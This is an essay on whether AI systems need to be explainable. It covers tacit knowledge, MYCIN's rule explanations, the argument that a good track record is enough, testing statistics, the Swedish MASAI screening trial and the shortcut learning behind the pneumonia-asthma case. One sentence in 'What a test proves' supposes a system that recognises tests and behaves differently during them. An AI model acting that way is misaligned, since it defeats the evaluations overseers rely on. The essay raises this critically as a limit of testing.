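# Does explainability matter when AI systems do tasks that nobody can put into words?

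## Why can designers build what they cannot describe?

Explainability in artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which people can find out why a system gave a particular output. Where programmers wrote the system's rules themselves, they can find out by reading the rules. But nearly everyone can recognise a face and nobody has managed to write down the rule for doing so, yet engineers have built systems that do it well. Much the same is true of reading a medical scan or making out a word in a noisy room. Whether anyone may rely on such a system without an explanation depends partly on how engineers were able to build it.

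Suppose someone tries to write a rule for recognising a friend's face. Brown eyes, a narrow nose and a gap between the front teeth will fit thousands of strangers. Measurements, such as the distance between the eyes divided by the length of the nose, would be more precise, but the people who recognise her do not know these numbers, and the numbers in a photograph change when she turns her head or stands under a street lamp. The rule needs another clause for every exception. Her brother recognises her in a fraction of a second without these clauses, and if someone asks him how, he will probably answer that it just looks like her.

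The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", and his leading example was faces. Knowledge that a person shows in doing a task but cannot fully state as rules is called tacit knowledge. Polanyi had already made the point about skills in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). He knew how to ride a bicycle and how to swim, but could not tell how he kept his balance or stayed afloat.

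Polanyi also had a theory of why. When people recognise a face, they attend to the face and only rely on its features. He held that nobody can know a thing in itself while relying on it in this way. Someone who turns all her attention to the nose no longer sees how it contributes to the face. If that is right, a lack of words does not fully explain the brother's silence. But the theory is about what the skilled person can report, so it leaves open whether an outsider with instruments could find the rule.

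### Why hand-written programs stopped short

For most of the history of computing, tacit knowledge was a practical obstacle, which the economist David Autor called Polanyi's paradox in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). A programmer has to understand every step of a task before writing a program to carry it out. Programmers can do this for payroll, multiplication and sorting a list of names, but not for cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, naming a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph or thinking up a hypothesis, because people do these things without knowing the procedure.

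The paradox also explains why roboticists found chess-like reasoning easy to program and the movements of a one-year-old nearly impossible, which had long puzzled them. People invented logic and arithmetic for formal problems, so the steps are already written down, but sight, balance and common sense evolved and have to be reverse-engineered before anyone can formalise them. Software can now do tasks that Autor used as examples in 2014, such as naming birds and writing persuasive paragraphs, but anyone who writes the rules by hand still faces the same constraint.

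AI researchers of the 1970s tried to put expert knowledge into words by interviewing specialists. They built expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as a large collection of if-then rules. One of the best known is MYCIN, which a team at Stanford built to advise doctors on infections. It could explain its reasoning, perhaps better than some later systems can. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, works through a consultation in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program prints that it is trying to determine the category of the organism, and that three facts about it are already settled: the result of a stain test, the rod shape, and the way it grows with or without oxygen. It then prints the rule it is applying: if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strongly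 suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria common in the gut. A second WHY shows the larger goal, which is to identify the organism. Typing HOW shows the rule, or the doctor's own earlier answer, that settled one of the facts.

The design made all of this possible with almost no extra work. The program reached its conclusions by applying rules, so translating those rules into English gave an accurate account of what it had done.

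The hard part was getting the rules. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described the work of the "knowledge engineer", who applies the tools of AI research to problems that call for an expert's knowledge. MYCIN's builders described the process in *Knowledge Engineering*. The expert tells the engineer which rules to add or change, the engineer makes the changes and reruns old cases to check that nothing has broken, and the two discuss any problems. Then the expert tries new cases until the program fails, and they start again. The builders considered the slowness of this loop one of the key problems in making an expert system. They also noticed that the words an expert uses with a novice are probably inadequate for solving hard problems, and the engineer is, by definition, closer to the novice. In *Experience Using EMYCIN*, an account of two systems built with MYCIN's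 general-purpose machinery, Bennett and Engelmore called the extraction of knowledge a "well-known and crucial bottleneck".

Even when experts could state their rules, the rules could leave out the reasons behind them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes trying to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the program did not include that reason, so students could not learn it from the program. When asked about rules that they believed and followed, the physicians often could not say why the rules were correct, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that Clancey concluded they were not reporting steps they had consciously taken.

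Years later, Clancey recalled labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He decided that a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". The program contained only what the three doctors had managed to put into words, so it lacked anything they noticed when glancing at a patient but could not describe.

### Specifying a task by examples

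In *Knowledge Engineering*, MYCIN's builders also mention, "for completeness", that a program might learn from large stores of recorded cases, such as hospital files. This could automate much of the extraction, but they had not tried it with MYCIN. Learning from recorded cases is now the usual approach, and its most common form is supervised learning, in which a program adjusts itself until its answers match the ones people have supplied.

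Suppose a system has to decide whether a photograph shows a particular woman, Anna. The first step is to collect, say, 10,000 photographs, each labelled 1 if it shows Anna and 0 if it does not. The labeller uses tacit knowledge of Anna's face but records only the 1 or 0. The computer receives each photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each dot, so a grey picture of 100 by 100 dots is a list of 10,000 numbers.

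The designer then chooses a model, which is a formula f that turns the list of numbers x into one output between 0 and 1. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. In a neural network, the most common kind of model for images, the formula has many layers of multiplication and addition, each followed by a simple bend or cut-off. The parameters are mostly the multipliers, and large networks have billions of them. The parameters start at random values, so the first outputs are useless.

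To improve them the designer needs an error measure. A simple one is the average squared difference between the outputs and the labels y over all n examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

If a photograph of Anna has the label 1 and the model's output is 0.3, that photograph contributes (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. Calculus gives, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the total error. The program moves all the parameters a small step η in that direction:

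θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The output for that photograph might rise to 0.4, which would lower its share of the error to 0.36. The program repeats the step many thousands of times, in practice on small batches of photographs, until the error stops falling much.

A low error on these photographs doesn't show that the model will work on new ones, since a program that simply stored all 10,000 with their labels would have no error and would be useless on the next picture. So the designer sets aside more labelled photographs, say 2,000, that are not used in the adjustment, and runs the finished model on them once. If it gets 1,940 right, its accuracy on this held-out test is 97 percent.

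The designer chose the examples, the form of the formula and the error measure, and somebody supplied the labels, but the designer wrote nothing about eyes or noses. Together, these choices and labels amount to an instruction to give these answers for these pictures and similar answers for similar pictures. People can therefore build what they cannot describe. They can describe the whole training procedure on a page, but nobody wrote the calculation that the parameters end up performing, and possibly nobody can read it afterwards.

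Autor describes machines that learn from examples as "inferring the rules that we tacitly apply", which slightly overstates what training does. Training favours any parameters whose outputs match the labels, whether or not the calculation resembles what happens in a human mind. The labels need not even come from a human skill. Using the sex recorded in patients' files as labels, models have learned to predict it from photographs of the retina, which eye doctors knew of no way to do.

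Learning from examples worked so well on tacit tasks that engineers applied it to other tasks too. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks this has gone too far. Insisting on written rules for recognizing faces was futile because nobody had any, but people do know the rules of a Rubik's Cube and a company's standard procedures, because they invented them. He points to researchers who trained a system to solve the cube from billions of examples and, on what he admits is anecdotal evidence, to firms that turn their written procedures into data so that a model can relearn them. He worries that people will find it harder to advise, question and correct systems that take no explicit knowledge from them. He grants that nobody yet has a fully principled way of combining learning with explicit knowledge, and that written knowledge may be only a first approximation that learning then refines.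 A company's manual, for example, may leave out much of what its staff do. Still, where good rules exist, designers can't justify ignoring them by saying that the task can't be described.

### Three things people mean by a black box

The usual complaint about trained systems is that they are black boxes, but people use the phrase to mean at least three things. They may mean that nobody can state the rule for the task. They may mean that people can inspect the trained model's calculations but can't follow them, because there are too many or they are too unlike human concepts. Or they may mean only that the owner won't show them the model.

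Secrecy is the easiest cause of opacity to separate from the others. A lender may score loan applicants with a twelve-line table that any clerk could apply, yet refuse to publish it. A company may publish every parameter of a neural network without helping readers understand why it gave a particular output. A court order to disclose would therefore reveal how the lender scores applicants, but would do very little to explain the network's outputs.

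People may be able to understand an AI system even when no one can say how to do the task it performs. People's ability to state a rule beforehand depends on what they know before training, but they can often read the trained model if the designer chose a readable form for its formula.

Experienced nurses might be able to tell which patients will get worse overnight without being able to say how they tell. A designer could collect their verdicts along with each patient's pulse, temperature and breathing rate, and fit a model that uses at most five yes-or-no questions. The result would be a rule that nobody knew at the start and that fits on a card. Learning programs of roughly this kind are old. *Knowledge Engineering* mentions Meta-DENDRAL, which worked out new if-then rules from examples for mass spectrometry, a method of identifying molecules. Conversely, a network that has learned the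 Rubik's Cube may be unreadable even though the rules of the puzzle are simple.

The designer would have to measure whether the nurses' card would be as accurate as a large network. For photographs, such a card very likely would not be, because a readable rule needs inputs that mean something to the reader, and the brightness of a single dot means nothing. So the bad inference often has a true conclusion for images, which may be why people still make it. It is much weaker for loans, hospital records and other cases where the inputs already have names.

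### Explaining a decision and justifying reliance

An explanation of a decision is an account of why the system gave this output rather than another. A justification is a set of grounds for relying on the system, or for accepting its decision, and it may or may not include an explanation. People can have either one without the other. MYCIN's printout explains a recommendation exactly, but if the doctor who supplied a rule was mistaken, the printout will show a perfectly clear path to the wrong drug. The test on the 2,000 photographs gives some grounds for relying on the Anna model and explains nothing about any of them. (An explanation can also be sincere and false, as people's reports of their own reasons sometimes are.)

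MYCIN's builders tended to treat the two together. Their *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives five reasons for wanting a system to explain its reasoning: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They argue that people who see how a system reasons on several test cases, and find that reasoning sensible, will be more likely to trust it on new cases. That is probably true, but people's trust in a system is separate from its error rate. An explanation good enough to persuade a doctor of a correct diagnosis might also persuade her of an incorrect one.

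How much this matters depends on who is asking. Designers want an explanation that helps them find faults. Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's developers, added its first explanation feature to help with debugging. It was a command that displayed the rule under consideration in programming code. A designer can put up with code but needs the explanation to be true of the mechanism, because a plausible but false one would lead to repairs in the wrong place.

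A user, such as a doctor treating a patient, has to decide whether to follow a particular output. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* stresses that physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on the advice, and cites a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable system. The doctor would benefit most from some sign of whether the system is wrong in this case.

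All five reasons concern people who build a system, approve it or consult it, rather than the person whose treatment, loan or job depends on the result. That person usually did not choose the system and cannot test it, and sees only one decision. A refused loan applicant may want to know what to change to get a different answer next time (recourse), or may want enough information to demand that the lender revoke the refusal (contestability). A list of the system's parameters would not help with either.

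Regulators ask whether the system as a whole breaks the law, whether it fails more often for one group than for another, and who is responsible when it does. They can learn little about this from an explanation of a single decision. They can often learn more from test records and a description of the training data. The owner may refuse to hand these over, but a regulator with the right powers can obtain them without anyone having to interpret the model.

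## Is a good track record enough?

Test records also lie behind the main argument against requiring explanations, which goes roughly like this:

1. People may rely on a process that gives the right result often enough for the purpose at hand.
2. Testers can find out how often it does so without looking inside it.
3. If a less accurate system takes the place of a more accurate one, more people will get a wrong diagnosis or a wrong dose.
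4. So designers who have to choose should not give up accuracy to get explanations.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, rejects the view that a good track record is enough but sets out the reasoning for it fairly. He compares it to the philosopher John Rawls's account of imperfect procedural justice. On that account, criminal trials are a just procedure if they convict the guilty and free the innocent often enough, and a verdict is justified when the court has followed the procedure, even if the verdict is wrong. A diagnosis from a well-tested system would be justified in the same way. The comparison is a little awkward for anyone who wants to do without explanations, because courts get much of their accuracy by making both sides give reasons. But it shows that the argument is about the procedure as a whole and allows for mistakes in single cases.

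### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London gave a well-known medical version of the argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks their evidence that the drugs helped was good enough. Buijsman reports London's conclusion that accuracy should come before explainability wherever people know little about the underlying causes, since a less accurate system misses some diseases and sends other patients for unnecessary tests.

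London also gives examples of doctors relying on explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Researchers stopped another trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol were getting lung cancer and dying more often than the comparison group. Insisting on a plausible mechanism would not have protected patients in either case.

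London's argument is about medicine as it is now. Structural engineers know enough about loads and materials to calculate whether a bridge will stand, and he does not suggest that they stop doing these calculations. He would also confine each AI system to the tasks people have tested it on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, makes a similar case in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). He mentions a model that predicted deaths in hospital partly from facts such as a visit by a priest. Doctors who learn this may stop trusting the model, since the visit does not cause the death. But if a patient has a day to live, the staff need to call the family, and Shah says that for this it is enough to know that the model was right nine of the last ten times. Nine out of ten is thin evidence, since a model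 that is right only 60 percent of the time would do that well about once in twenty tries. The example still works because the action does not depend on the cause. A doctor who hoped to prevent the death would need to know its cause, which the priest's visit does not reveal.

Regulators approve a drug largely on the basis of what happened to patients who took it, so the analogy with drugs supports relying on an AI system only if it has been tested in a comparable way. The test on the 2,000 photographs of Anna measured agreement with labels, as does an accuracy test on stored scans, and neither measures effects on anyone's health.

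A defender of unexplained medical AI can also point to the institutions that oversee drugs. Regulators review safety and efficacy before a drug is sold, hospitals and public insurers decide whether to pay for it, and professional standards govern how doctors use it. None of this requires the prescriber to know how the drug works. Patients who agree to take lithium are told its risks and benefits, and most people seem to accept that as informed consent. Regulators could ask for more, such as regular outside audits, when software keeps changing after approval. Critics often complain that regulators accept evidence for medical devices that is too weak. If they are right, they should demand better evidence, and it is not obvious that demanding explanations would help.

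### Three problems explanations are meant to solve

Maya Krishnan, another philosopher whose work Buijsman discusses, asked in 2020 which problems explanations were supposed to solve and whether people could solve them another way.

Krishnan uses reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, to answer the worry that a decision-maker needs an explanation before she is entitled to believe an AI system's output. For example, people know that it is raining by looking out of the window, though almost none of them could describe how their eyes and brain turn light into that belief.

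Another is discrimination. She answers that auditors can compare outcomes for different groups, and that engineers have methods for correcting unfair differences without explaining the model. If a lender's system wrongly refuses 5 percent of the men who would have repaid and 15 percent of the women, auditors can see the problem by comparing the two figures. But they need outcomes for everyone, which a single applicant never has. The figures also don't show why the gap exists, and engineers may need to know that to close it without creating another.

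Krishnan's remaining problem is what to do when the system and a person's judgement conflict. Test records can help here too. Suppose a doctor and a system each give a yes-or-no diagnosis for the same 1,000 patients. The system diagnoses 900 correctly and the doctor 830. They disagree on 150 patients, of whom the system diagnoses 110 correctly and the doctor 40. Someone who knew nothing else should side with the system. But the doctor often knows more, such as that the patient moved during the scan. The 40 cases show that she is sometimes right to overrule the system, but the totals don't show when.

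### What makes a system reliable

Much depends on what "reliable" means. Durán and Jongsma (2021) give the fullest account in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They call it computational reliabilism and take it from *Grounds for trust*, where Durán and Formanek (2018) developed it for computer simulations. Durán and Jongsma's example is an imaginary black box, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. On this account, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because the process that produced it yields trustworthy results most of the time.

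To find out whether a program is reliable, developers look for what Durán and Formanek call reliability indicators. They can compare the program's results with known solutions (verification) and with experimental data (validation). Robustness analysis helps them find out whether a result is merely an artefact of how they built the model. They can also consider how well similar methods have worked and what experts in the subject think.

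Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations often fail to supply the missing grounds for trust. To explain a black box, engineers commonly build a second program that shows which variables mattered. Users need a reason to believe that its heat map or diagram matches the first program, however convincing it looks, and the second program may be just as hard to inspect. This is a good objection to explanations that come from a separate program, but it doesn't apply to a model that people can read directly, like the card of five questions fitted to the nurses' verdicts.

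In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) shows that this notion of reliability covers more than accuracy. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a common measure of performance. Durán reads this as being right about 95 percent of the time, but strictly it is the chance that the network gives a random photograph from the criminal group a higher score than a random one from the other group. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán still calls it unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and on social and economic conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects these to facial features such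 as the distance between someone's eyes.

A stricter believer in track records could reply that more testing would have been enough, because the network would probably fail on photographs from other sources. Durán suspects this too. The two would disagree only if the network stayed accurate everywhere. The believer would then let the police use it, while Durán would still say that they had no justification for believing its verdicts. Most people would probably side with Durán, but that means giving up the idea that a good score is enough by itself. They would also be asking whether the inputs could plausibly bear on the answer, which requires more than counting errors but less than explaining each decision.

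Durán admits that he cannot fully say how much weight each indicator should get or what to do when indicators conflict, so a hospital with excellent validation results but sceptical experts would get little guidance. Durán and Jongsma say at the start of their paper that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but later they call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. If they mean the later statement, they are much closer to their opponents than their title suggests.

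Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a justified belief settles what to do. Suppose a reliable system detects a raised risk that a premature baby will develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both groups would say that they were putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, including this gap between justified belief and justified action. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a more recent statement of the theory, claims more cautiously that reliability gives people defeasible reasons, which further information can override, to take an output into account when they deliberate and act.

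### The surgeon with the better cure rate

In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people on Twitter to suppose that they had cancer and could choose between a black-box AI surgeon that cured 90 percent of its patients and a human surgeon who cured 80 percent. He then asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

Most people presumably don't, and if the figures are what they seem to be it is hard to argue with them. But the question takes a lot for granted. To begin with, it assumes that the two surgeons treat similar patients. Suppose their records looked like this:

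| | AI surgeon | Human surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Easier cases cured | 855 of 900 (95%) | 480 of 500 (96%) |
| Harder cases cured | 45 of 100 (45%) | 320 of 500 (64%) |
| All cases cured | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

The AI surgeon has the better overall record only because it mostly gets the easier cases, and it is the worse choice for every patient. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the surgeons would remove this problem without anyone having to explain how the AI surgeon works.

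The question also limits the choice to two surgeons. The choice would be much less stark if there were a third, with an 89 percent cure rate and a method that people can follow. Buijsman points out that studies comparing accuracy with measures of explainability have not found a clear trade-off between them. Where there is no trade-off, the argument gives designers no reason to choose a model that people can't follow.

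The patient wants a cure, and the cure rate measures that. But a refused loan applicant and the lender want different things, so a system that does well by the lender's measure may do nothing for the applicant. Hinton also asked only about a ban. Someone who thinks the AI surgeon should be legal can still want an explanation when an operation goes wrong, if only so that engineers can fix the fault.

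### What a test proves

Hinton simply stated the cure rates, but in practice somebody has to estimate them from a limited number of cases. Suppose a system makes no mistakes on 1,000 test cases. If its true failure rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

A system that fails on more than 0.3 percent of cases has less than about a 5 percent chance of getting through 1,000 cases without a failure. If a system does get through, statisticians therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases tested. A hospital network that runs the system on a million scans could still see up to about 3,000 failures, which would be consistent with the test. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the testers would need about 300,000 cases without a single failure.

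Most systems make some mistakes. If one gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000) ≈ 0.019

or about 2 percentage points either way. This matters for claims that explainability costs accuracy. Suppose an opaque model scores 90 percent and a readable one 89 percent, each on its own 1,000 cases. The margin on the difference is about 2.7 points, so the test gives very little reason to think that the opaque model is better. (Running both models on the same cases usually gives a sharper comparison.) With only 50 patients for each of Hinton's surgeons, even a gap of 10 points could easily be luck.

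These calculations hold only if the test cases resemble the ones the system will meet in use, which is no longer true after a distribution shift. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatment. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched what local doctors considered best. He takes this as a sign that a system may be reliable only locally, though the comparison doesn't show whether Watson or the local doctors were right. Test results may also be a poor guide to behaviour in use if the system can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

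The Watson example also shows why testers have to measure the right outcome. If radiologists labelled the test scans, a system can score 100 percent by repeating all their mistakes, while a system that finds a tumour they overlooked would be marked wrong.

The errors must also be independent. If the 1,000 scans come from only 100 patients, and the system tends to be right or wrong about all of a patient's scans together, the testers have closer to 100 cases. The upper limit on the error rate after a clean record then rises from 0.3 percent to about 3 percent. Shared errors also matter once the system is in use, because copies of one model in 500 hospitals will all misjudge the same kind of patient, while 500 radiologists will make at least some different mistakes.

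### A trial with 105,915 women

Researchers in Sweden avoided several of these difficulties by testing AI in the country's breast cancer screening programme and tracking what happened to the women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, according to Lund University, an AI system gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The system also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

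The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to the usual double reading. The women were aged 40 to 74, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*. Because the assignment was random, neither group had noticeably easier cases.

In earlier results reported by Nordic Life Science, radiologists with AI support found 29 percent more cancers and did 44 percent less reading, without more false alarms. But the number of cancers found can be a misleading measure, because some small tumours would never have caused the patient problems. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports on interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did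 not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. A screening method that misses dangerous tumours should lead to more interval cancers.

ReachMD's *AI-Supported Mammography Met Noninferiority For Interval Cancers* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5 percent in both groups, epocrates reports. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 73.8 percent with the usual double reading and significantly higher with AI support. The other published figures imply that sensitivity with AI support was about 80 percent.

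According to the press text on ecancer, AI support reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12 percent. That figure comes from rates of 1.55 and 1.76, based on roughly 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other. A rough calculation from those counts gives a range from about 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The researchers had designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed beforehand, and they found that it was not. Gommers and colleagues conclude that health services may consider adopting AI-supported screening, which seems about right, especially as it saves so much of the radiologists' time.

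The researchers could compare the two groups without knowing why the system gave each woman her score. The marks on the mammograms must have made the system easier to check, because they showed radiologists where to look, but they didn't show why a spot was suspicious. So the trial is good evidence that a health service can use outcomes to show that an opaque system is safe enough, though it covers only radiologists working with this system in an organised Swedish programme. Radiologists still read every scan, and nobody tested what would happen if they stopped. The trial's design had the advantage of measuring the effect of the radiologists and the system together, since a system's own accuracy can differ a good deal from that of the final decisions.

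### Answers that people can check

Some tasks don't require a track record because users can easily check each answer. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes a little work, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they are right. A program that found factors by a method nobody understood, and was wrong nine times out of ten, would still be useful because its users could throw away the wrong answers.

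People can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language without knowing how it was produced. Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. If the kernel accepts a proof written by an AI model, the theorem follows from the axioms and definitions. A mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the one people care about, since a correct proof about a badly defined object is of little use. The proof may also help her understand why the theorem is true, but not why the model wrote that proof rather than another.

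Suppose a company publishes a hundred mathematical papers written by its model, and only sixty of them come with Lean proofs. Readers of the other forty have to work through the arguments themselves or rely on the model's track record. They should be careful about basing that record on the sixty, because the results that nobody has formalised may well be harder or of a different kind.

Most practical tasks fall somewhere in between. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Durán asks what justified the researchers in believing this. They did not have to rely on the system alone for long, because doctors can test a suggested drug on patients. With mammograms, only some of the answers get checked. A suspicious scan leads to more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, so a false alarm usually comes to light soon.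 But a clear scan leads to no further tests until the next round of screening, so the Swedish researchers had to wait two years to count the cancers that screening had missed.

### Where the argument holds

The argument does show that the lack of an explanation is not enough reason to reject a system. It is strongest for tasks like reading scans, transcribing speech or forecasting rain. These tasks come up often, people agree on what counts as a right answer, and they eventually learn whether the system gave it. If a careful test shows that the opaque system makes fewer mistakes than any alternative, refusing to use it will harm people.

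The case for relying on a track record is much weaker where nobody can collect one. A system for predicting wars or reactor accidents would have very few cases to learn from or be judged on. For some other decisions, such as which prisoner deserves early release, people disagree about the right answer. Lending can be only partly tested, because a lender finds out whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the ones it refused would have done so. It can therefore only guess at its mistaken refusals, which are the mistakes that applicants complain about.

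Some of the argument's defenders set a similar limit for a different reason. Shah, who thinks testing is enough for much of medicine, told Stanford HAI that the law should require a causal explanation when an automated system denies people jobs, bail, loans or housing, to ensure the decisions are fair. Even within medicine, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The Swedish screening system would be acceptable by that standard because a radiologist reads every scan.

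People who care only about outcomes may still want to look inside a model. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem in so far as it gets in the way of particular purposes, one of which is making sure that a model generalises beyond the cases its developers used to build and test it. A hospital about to buy a system that scored very well elsewhere needs to know whether the score will hold for its own patients. It can run its own test, which takes time and enough local cases, or try to find out what the score depended on.

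## What can a good test score hide?

A score does not show what it depended on, and an average can hide a lot. Suppose a system is right about 900 of 1,000 test patients, and 50 of the 1,000 have a pacemaker. The system could be right about only 30 of those 50, or 60 percent, if it is right about 870 of the other 950, or about 91.6 percent:

0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.916 ≈ 0.90

An overall score of 90 percent can hide a score of 60 percent for patients with pacemakers. Testers can find the gap by reporting that group's score separately, if they think of pacemakers. With 50 such patients, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so testers would learn that the system does worse on this group but not precisely how much worse.

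More careful reporting fixes much of this. But a system can do well on every group in the test and still be unfit for use. It may rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the data but has no bearing on the task. The cases it handles may change after the test. Or developers may have trained it on a label that differs from what people care about.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

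*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of this kind. In the mid-1990s a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks did best. On one set of records their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up a weighted score. AUC, the measure on which Wu and Zhang's face network did well, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

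The team decided not to use the networks. They had also trained a less accurate program that learned if-then rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide which patients to send home would have sent home people who needed intensive care to survive.

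The usual held-out test could not reveal the problem, because the held-out patients came from the same records and had received the same care. A model that gave asthma patients a low risk was right about them, and a model that gave them a high risk, as makes medical sense, would have scored worse. Separate results for asthma patients would have looked fine too. The records showed how often patients died after the usual treatment, but the doctors needed to know how often they would die without it. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says that the unrepaired pneumonia model is correct for an insurer's purposes but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

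Nobody showed that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule. The team inferred it because the rule-based program had learned the rule, which seems reasonable, since logistic regression had learned it too. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they worried more about what else the networks might have learned. For example, if pregnant women also received prompt care, a network might recommend sending them home. So the team used logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

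Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of readable model. It has a separate curve for each fact about the patient, plus a few for pairs of facts, and adds up the values:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted chance of death, β₀ sets the average level, and each f is a graph that a doctor can look at. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the sum, and one point raises a 10 percent risk to about 23 percent. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to read.

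Anyone who looked at the graph for asthma could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and could set the graph to zero or redraw it. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, the people working on the problem in the 1990s had not known about the chest pain pattern because the rule-based program had no rule about it, and they recognised it only when they could read a more accurate model.

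But people can't always explain the patterns they see in a readable model. The graph for age showed the risk jumping at 67 and again at 86. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or chance. They could interpret the asthma graph because they already knew that asthma is dangerous and could find out what hospitals did about it.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

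The asthma pattern concerned the patient, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found networks that did well partly by detecting where an X-ray came from. They trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and also tested them on X-rays from Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34.2 percent in the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 percent in the NIH images, partly because Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia even when the report mentioned it only as a possibility.

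A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. More surprisingly, its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

The score for the pool is higher than the score for either part because AUC compares pairs of patients. In most of the pairs from the pool, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without comes from the NIH, so knowing the hospital is enough to put them in the right order. When Zech and colleagues ranked the images only by how common pneumonia was at each hospital, they got an AUC of 0.861.

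A network trained to tell the two hospitals apart was right about more than 99.9 percent of their images. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But cropping out the corner would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital.

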